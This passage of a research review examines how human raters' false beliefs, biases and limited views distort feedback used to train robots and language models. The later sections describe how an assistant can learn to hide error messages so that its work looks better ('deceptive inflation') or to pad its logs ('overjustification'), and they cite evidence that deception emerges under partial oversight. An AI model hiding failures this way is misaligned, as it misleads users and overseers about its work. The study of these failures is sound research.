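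In the test with human participants, a robot fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella would keep it dry but might make it spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one. People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale), although the researchers had set it to spill less. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83).

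The program correctly inferred both differences between the groups from the ratings. A version that assumed people knew the real risk of spilling got the difference in concern about rain backwards. The result is promising, but each group had only 12 valid participants. The check also compared group averages, so it doesn't show that the program can identify one person's beliefs.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, address false beliefs about what the agent has done. They cite a 2017 case in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People sometimes approved because the hand seemed on video to be holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the designer knows that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball, the learning algorithm can treat their approval as approval of grasping.

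The model describes behaviour by its features, such as "near the ball" and "holding the ball". The evaluator's rating adds up the values of the features she believes are present, while the behaviour's true worth depends on the features that are actually present. Suppose she rates one video 5 because she thinks the hand is both near the ball and holding it, and another 1 because it clearly shows the hand near the ball but not holding it. Being near the ball is therefore worth 1 and holding it is worth 4. If the hand in the first video wasn't really holding the ball, its behaviour was worth 1, not 5.

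If every video looked like the first, the program could learn only that the two values add up to 5. Lang and Forré prove that a program can work out the value of all possible behaviour from the ratings if every real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator has believed she saw. The designer needs a model flexible enough to represent her beliefs, but not an exact one. In this theoretical work, they suggest building it from large pretrained models.

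How accurate a model of the trainer's beliefs must be depends on how those beliefs affect behaviour. In simulations by Hong and colleagues, the error in the inferred reward depended more closely on how much a false belief changed people's actions than on how far the belief was from the truth.

Data from Shaheen and colleagues' 2026 paper on Elfie's routes could help test an algorithm that infers a trainer's beliefs from feedback, though they didn't propose one. Such an algorithm should be able to infer participants' slip ratings without being given them.

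### Fear or preference?

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what people want from how they err, which limits all these methods. The same actions could come from someone pursuing one goal well or another goal badly, and choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the right one.

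Suppose a woman steers a delivery robot from her shed to her house. She always takes the path round a pond, although a footbridge is safe and would save 6 minutes. She may fear that the robot will fall off the bridge, or she may not want wheel marks on it. The robot should learn to use the bridge if she is only afraid, but should stay off it if she cares about the marks.

Say that each minute costs her 1 point and losing the robot would cost 100. She avoids the bridge if

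100p + b > 6

where p is the chance she gives the robot of falling in and b is how much the wheel marks bother her. A fear of 7% with no concern about marks explains her route. So does no fear with b = 7, or a fear of 4% with b = 3. Watching her take the same path a thousand times wouldn't tell these apart.

Changing the robot's value can help separate p from b. Suppose she starts using the bridge once it saves 10 minutes when the robot is worth 100 points, and once it saves 6 minutes when the robot is an old one worth 50. Then 100p + b = 10 and 50p + b = 6, so p is 8% and b is 2. But this assumes that she weighs risks correctly. Someone who believes the risk is 4% and gives it twice the weight it deserves would make the same choices.

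The designer could also put rails on the bridge. If she then uses it, she was probably afraid before, provided she trusts the rails and doesn't mind how they look. Or the designer could ask her to practise on a bridge where marks don't matter, as in the Lunar Lander method, and assume she is equally afraid of both bridges.

The simplest approach is to ask her how likely the robot is to fall in and whether she minds the marks. Gong and Zhang asked their participants two questions of this kind, but only to check the program's answers. A program that used people's answers would have to assume that they know their own reasons and report them honestly. This assumption is often reasonable, but the program can't verify it from her route.

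Gong and Zhang reply that the proof applies only when the designer doesn't know how people turn wishes and beliefs into behaviour. Their program assumes a particular way of planning, so the proof doesn't rule it out. They concede that several answers may still fit the data. This happens in the bridge example, where the formula also assumes a particular way of planning, but her usual route fits many combinations of fear and preference.

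Learning the beliefs separately from the rewards seems to help. In a simulation in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, a method that inferred rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from tasks with known goals.

### When a bias helps

A person's bias can make their wishes easier for a program to infer, if the program has a good model of that bias. *Human irrationality* reports that in all three environments it tested, people with certain kinds and amounts of bias revealed more about their rewards than rational people did, when the program modelled each person correctly. The paper also proves that biased behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than rational behaviour.

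Its example is short-sightedness, which can make a person's choices more informative. Suppose a prize worth 1 is two steps away and a bigger one, worth either 3 or 10, is ten steps away. A person who discounts prizes by 5% per step chooses the bigger one in both cases, so her choice doesn't reveal whether that prize is worth 3 or 10. If she discounts by 20% per step, she values the near prize at 0.64 and the distant one at 0.32 or 1.07. She then takes the near prize if the distant one is worth 3 and the distant one if it is worth 10, so her choice reveals its value.

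But if the program wrongly assumes a discount rate of 0.95 and she takes the near prize, it will infer that the distant prize is worth less than about 1.5 to her, when it is worth 3.

Fear can be informative in the same way. Someone who thinks the bridge is safe and doesn't mind the marks will use it even if she is in very little hurry. Someone who sees a 4% risk will use it only if saving 6 minutes is worth more than 4 points to her, so her choice shows how much she values her time. The program needs her 4% estimate to infer this, and may have to request it from her.

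## Do the same mistakes affect people who judge language models?

People who compare a chatbot's answers do much the same job as people who compare clips of a car. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second program that scores each answer, so that the scores explain the raters' choices as well as possible under the usual exponential formula. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the systems trained with RLHF or a variant of it.

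A rater has less information than the people who taught Sophie to bake. She sees a few finished answers and seldom sees the model learn from her choices, so she can't discover, as they did, that one kind of feedback isn't working. A chatbot also describes itself as a person would, with phrases like "I think" and "I'm not sure", while the cleaning robot only moved around.

### How many people think a chatbot has experiences?

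The University of Waterloo publicised a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming with the claim that two-thirds of people think tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness. In July 2023, Colombatto and Fleming had asked 300 people in the United States to rate ChatGPT from 1 (clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly has them). A third chose 1, and the two-thirds figure counts everyone who chose 2 or more.

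Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 people the same question in the summer of 2024. 43% chose 1 and 57% chose a higher rating, but the median was only 6. Most people did not rule out consciousness, which is a much weaker position than thinking that ChatGPT is conscious. The researchers suspect that ratings were lower than in 2023 because the two samples differed. In the first study, people who used ChatGPT more gave it higher ratings. In the second, chatbot use made no clear difference, but people who often used companion apps such as Replika gave higher ratings.

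Surveys that let people answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" give lower figures. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that one in five US adults in 2023 believed that some AI systems were already sentient. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples from late 2024. In a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults, 17% said that sentient robots or AIs exist, 45% said they don't and 38% weren't sure. Among 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for paid studies, 11% said yes and 64% said no. Colombatto and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, so the wording of the question probably explains most of the gap between their 57% and this 11%.

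As with robots, people may say such things without believing them (*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, 2026). *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems had none.

Talking about a chatbot in this way can be useful. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out the argument that people can predict ChatGPT's answers by treating it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant with matching beliefs and goals. Its developers trained it to behave like one, so it suits Dennett's intentional stance well.

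First-person language seems to encourage people to see a mind. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a chatbot's self-reflection and emotional expression did more to make it seem conscious than its apparent knowledge did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of a phrase with this effect. But the same cue could make the chatbot seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others.

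### Do people rely more on a chatbot that seems to have a mind?

Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether people who saw more of a mind in ChatGPT followed its advice more often. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and it was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

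Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of ten mental states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and pleasure. The average rating was 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. People who gave higher ratings for intelligence took the advice more often, while those who gave higher ratings for experience took it slightly less often. Ratings of consciousness had almost no relation to advice-taking (r = −0.10), but people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25), so their stated trust was a poor guide to whether they took its advice.

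The researchers didn't change anyone's beliefs, so these correlations may have other causes. Taking advice is also a different task from comparing answers. But if raters are similar to the participants, a false belief about what a model can do should affect their labels more than a belief that it has feelings. The researchers note that the results could differ for advice about relationships or mental health, where people may care more about whether the adviser has emotions.

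### What one answer leads people to expect

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how seeing one answer changes people's expectations about another. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests and covered subjects from law to basic arithmetic.

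For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs likely to change people's estimates, and asked mostly about those. They collected 18,972 examples. For random pairs, BERT's predicted chance that people would revise their estimate averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Reasonable expectations can make a better model less useful. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, and a user would ask it only arithmetic questions, which it always gets right. Another model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who sees this model's successes may trust it with all of mathematics. If she asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus questions, a third of its answers will be wrong.

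Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well each model's performance matched people's expectations. When the score gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, GPT-4 did best. When it gave wrong answers 99 times as much weight, GPT-4 did worst, scoring 0.379, while Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored 0.392. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

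But the difference between the models is tiny. With such a heavy weight, the score almost entirely reflects people's average doubt about questions the model gets wrong, so both scores mean that people would give the model slightly more than a 60% chance of being right on those questions. The researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions for this comparison, and used BERT to predict people's expectations instead of asking them. The results are better evidence that people would be overconfident about all eight models than that they would be most overconfident about GPT-4. All eight models are now old, and Vafa and colleagues expected that people's generalisations might change as they got to know the technology.

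### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A rater also has to judge the answer she is shown. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They couldn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

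The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The table shows the results for 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
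| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right, especially on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People who expected the models' usual accuracy would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling which answers were wrong. A better explanation is that most of them knew little about the subjects and had to rely on how the explanation sounded.

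In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and trusted "I am not sure" least. They also trusted longer explanations more, although these didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence.

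When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's judgements were more accurate. Developers could help raters by making a model's wording show when its confidence is low. But phrases like "I might be wrong" also make a chatbot seem conscious to some people, so the same change could help raters judge its ability while encouraging them to see feelings in it.

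Later work on the models' side of this gap has found similar results. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published scores for how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Most scores on realistic factual questions fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 304 people in which detailed answers that expressed medium confidence changed people's beliefs the most. The surest-sounding answer therefore isn't always the most persuasive. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that arguments written by GPT-4o swayed people's judgements of how plausible an answer was. Both papers study the effect of what people read, which may not depend on what they believe about the model.

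If a rater always chose the answer she was more confident in, a score of 0.59 would mean she preferred a right answer to a wrong one only 59% of the time. Real raters may do better, because they can infer from two conflicting answers to the same question that at least one is wrong, and they may be able to look up the correct one. If they trust longer answers more, the reward model could learn to reward length. But Steyvers and colleagues didn't ask anyone to compare two answers and didn't train a model, so their study can't show how large either effect would be.

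### When the rater can't see what the system did

Some systems also do work that the rater never sees, such as reading web pages or running commands. Lang and colleagues analysed a rater who sees only a log of what an assistant did. She forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers the work that seems more valuable given that belief. The standard learning method assumes she saw everything, so it learns how good the work looks to her instead of how good it is.

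In one of their examples, an assistant can try to install software, with or without a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, either it failed and the assistant hid the error, or the assistant never tried. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −4 because the user doesn't find out about it. Not trying is worth 0. The installation succeeds half the time when the assistant tries it, and a success looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant used the command.

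| What the assistant does | Real average value | Value to a rater who thinks a silent log means a hidden failure 25% of the time | Value to one who thinks so 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

The trusting rater values a silent log at 0.25 × (−4) = −1 and a visible error at −2, so her labels train the assistant to hide errors. The suspicious rater's labels train it to show them. Lang and colleagues call the trusting rater's result deceptive inflation, meaning that the system looks better than the best policy would because she overestimates its work more than she would overestimate the best policy's.

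Too much suspicion can also do harm. In the researchers' second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant produces a long log that the rater would rather not read. If she thinks a missing message means the assistant skipped the installation, her labels teach it to produce the log every time. The researchers call this overjustification, because the assistant makes its work less valuable to keep the rater from underestimating it.

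They proved that these are the only two ways to go wrong when the same events always produce the same log. If a policy is best according to the labels but not in reality, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that the labels rank lower.

The trusting rater's belief might have been correct at first. Suppose the assistant hid errors so rarely that only a quarter of silent logs concealed one. Once her labels have taught it to hide every error, every silent log conceals one. If she knew this, she would value a silent log at −4 and start to prefer visible errors. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who knew exactly how the system behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would give correct feedback on average. But she can't learn from the logs how the assistant now behaves, so somebody would have to show her complete records of its recent work.

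The paper's experiments used a simulated rater in four versions of these tasks. The standard method never found the best policy, while a method that accounted for the rater's beliefs and limited view found it in three of the four, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Lang and Forré later pursued the same idea in their work on modelling evaluators' beliefs.

Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Wen and others and by Denison and others, as detailed evidence from trained language models that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators see only part of what a system does or have little time. This supports the concern about hidden behaviour, but it doesn't separate the effect of what raters expect from the effect of what they can't check.

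### Which of the robot findings carry over?

Some of the problems with robots depend on how the trainer gives feedback. A rater who compares two whole answers doesn't reward separate steps, so she can't create the kind of reward loop that kept the simulated dogs out of the house. There is also no silence to interpret, because she always picks one of the answers.

Comparisons also protect feedback against changes in a rater's standards. Suppose a rater has just read some excellent answers and now values every answer one point less than before. The exponential formula uses only the difference between the two answers' values, so it predicts the same choices as before. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings lack this protection, so the findings about fading praise and contrast effects are more likely to apply to them.

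Beliefs about a language model's skill may also affect feedback differently than beliefs about a robot's skill. A driving clip ends before the viewer knows what the car will do next, but a complete answer to a factual question has no next step to predict. A rater's opinion of the model can still affect her label if she can't tell whether the answer is right, or if she uses that opinion to decide how carefully to check. When she judges unfinished work, such as the first part of a long programming task, she also has to guess how well the model will continue.

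The table separates what researchers have measured with language models from what comes from theory or from other kinds of agent.

| Step | Evidence from language models | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People see a mind in the system | Surveys about ChatGPT and AI in general | Studies of the robot iCub |
| People misjudge what it can do | Experiments by Vafa and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues | Observers of learning robots |
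| These beliefs change their labels | An inference; none of the experiments described here tested it | Driving videos and the planned routes for Elfie |
| The changed labels make the trained system worse | Theory and a simulated rater | Simulated trainers on grids |

If false beliefs do change labels, collecting more labels may not correct the error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about raters' moods. It proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that people who review distressing material for a long time come to prefer answers that comfort and validate. Independent errors tend to cancel out over many labels, but a mood shared by many raters pushes their labels in the same direction. A widespread false belief about what language models can do would have the same effect.

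It is unclear whether raters who think highly of a model would judge it more leniently or more strictly. People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent accepted more of its advice, which suggests that raters would accept more of its mistakes. But people corrected the competent robot arm sooner than the incompetent one, and gave harsher feedback to dogs with a better record, which suggests that raters might be stricter. To find out, researchers could show all raters the same pairs of answers, randomly tell each rater that either a strong or a weak model wrote them, and train a separate model on each group's labels.
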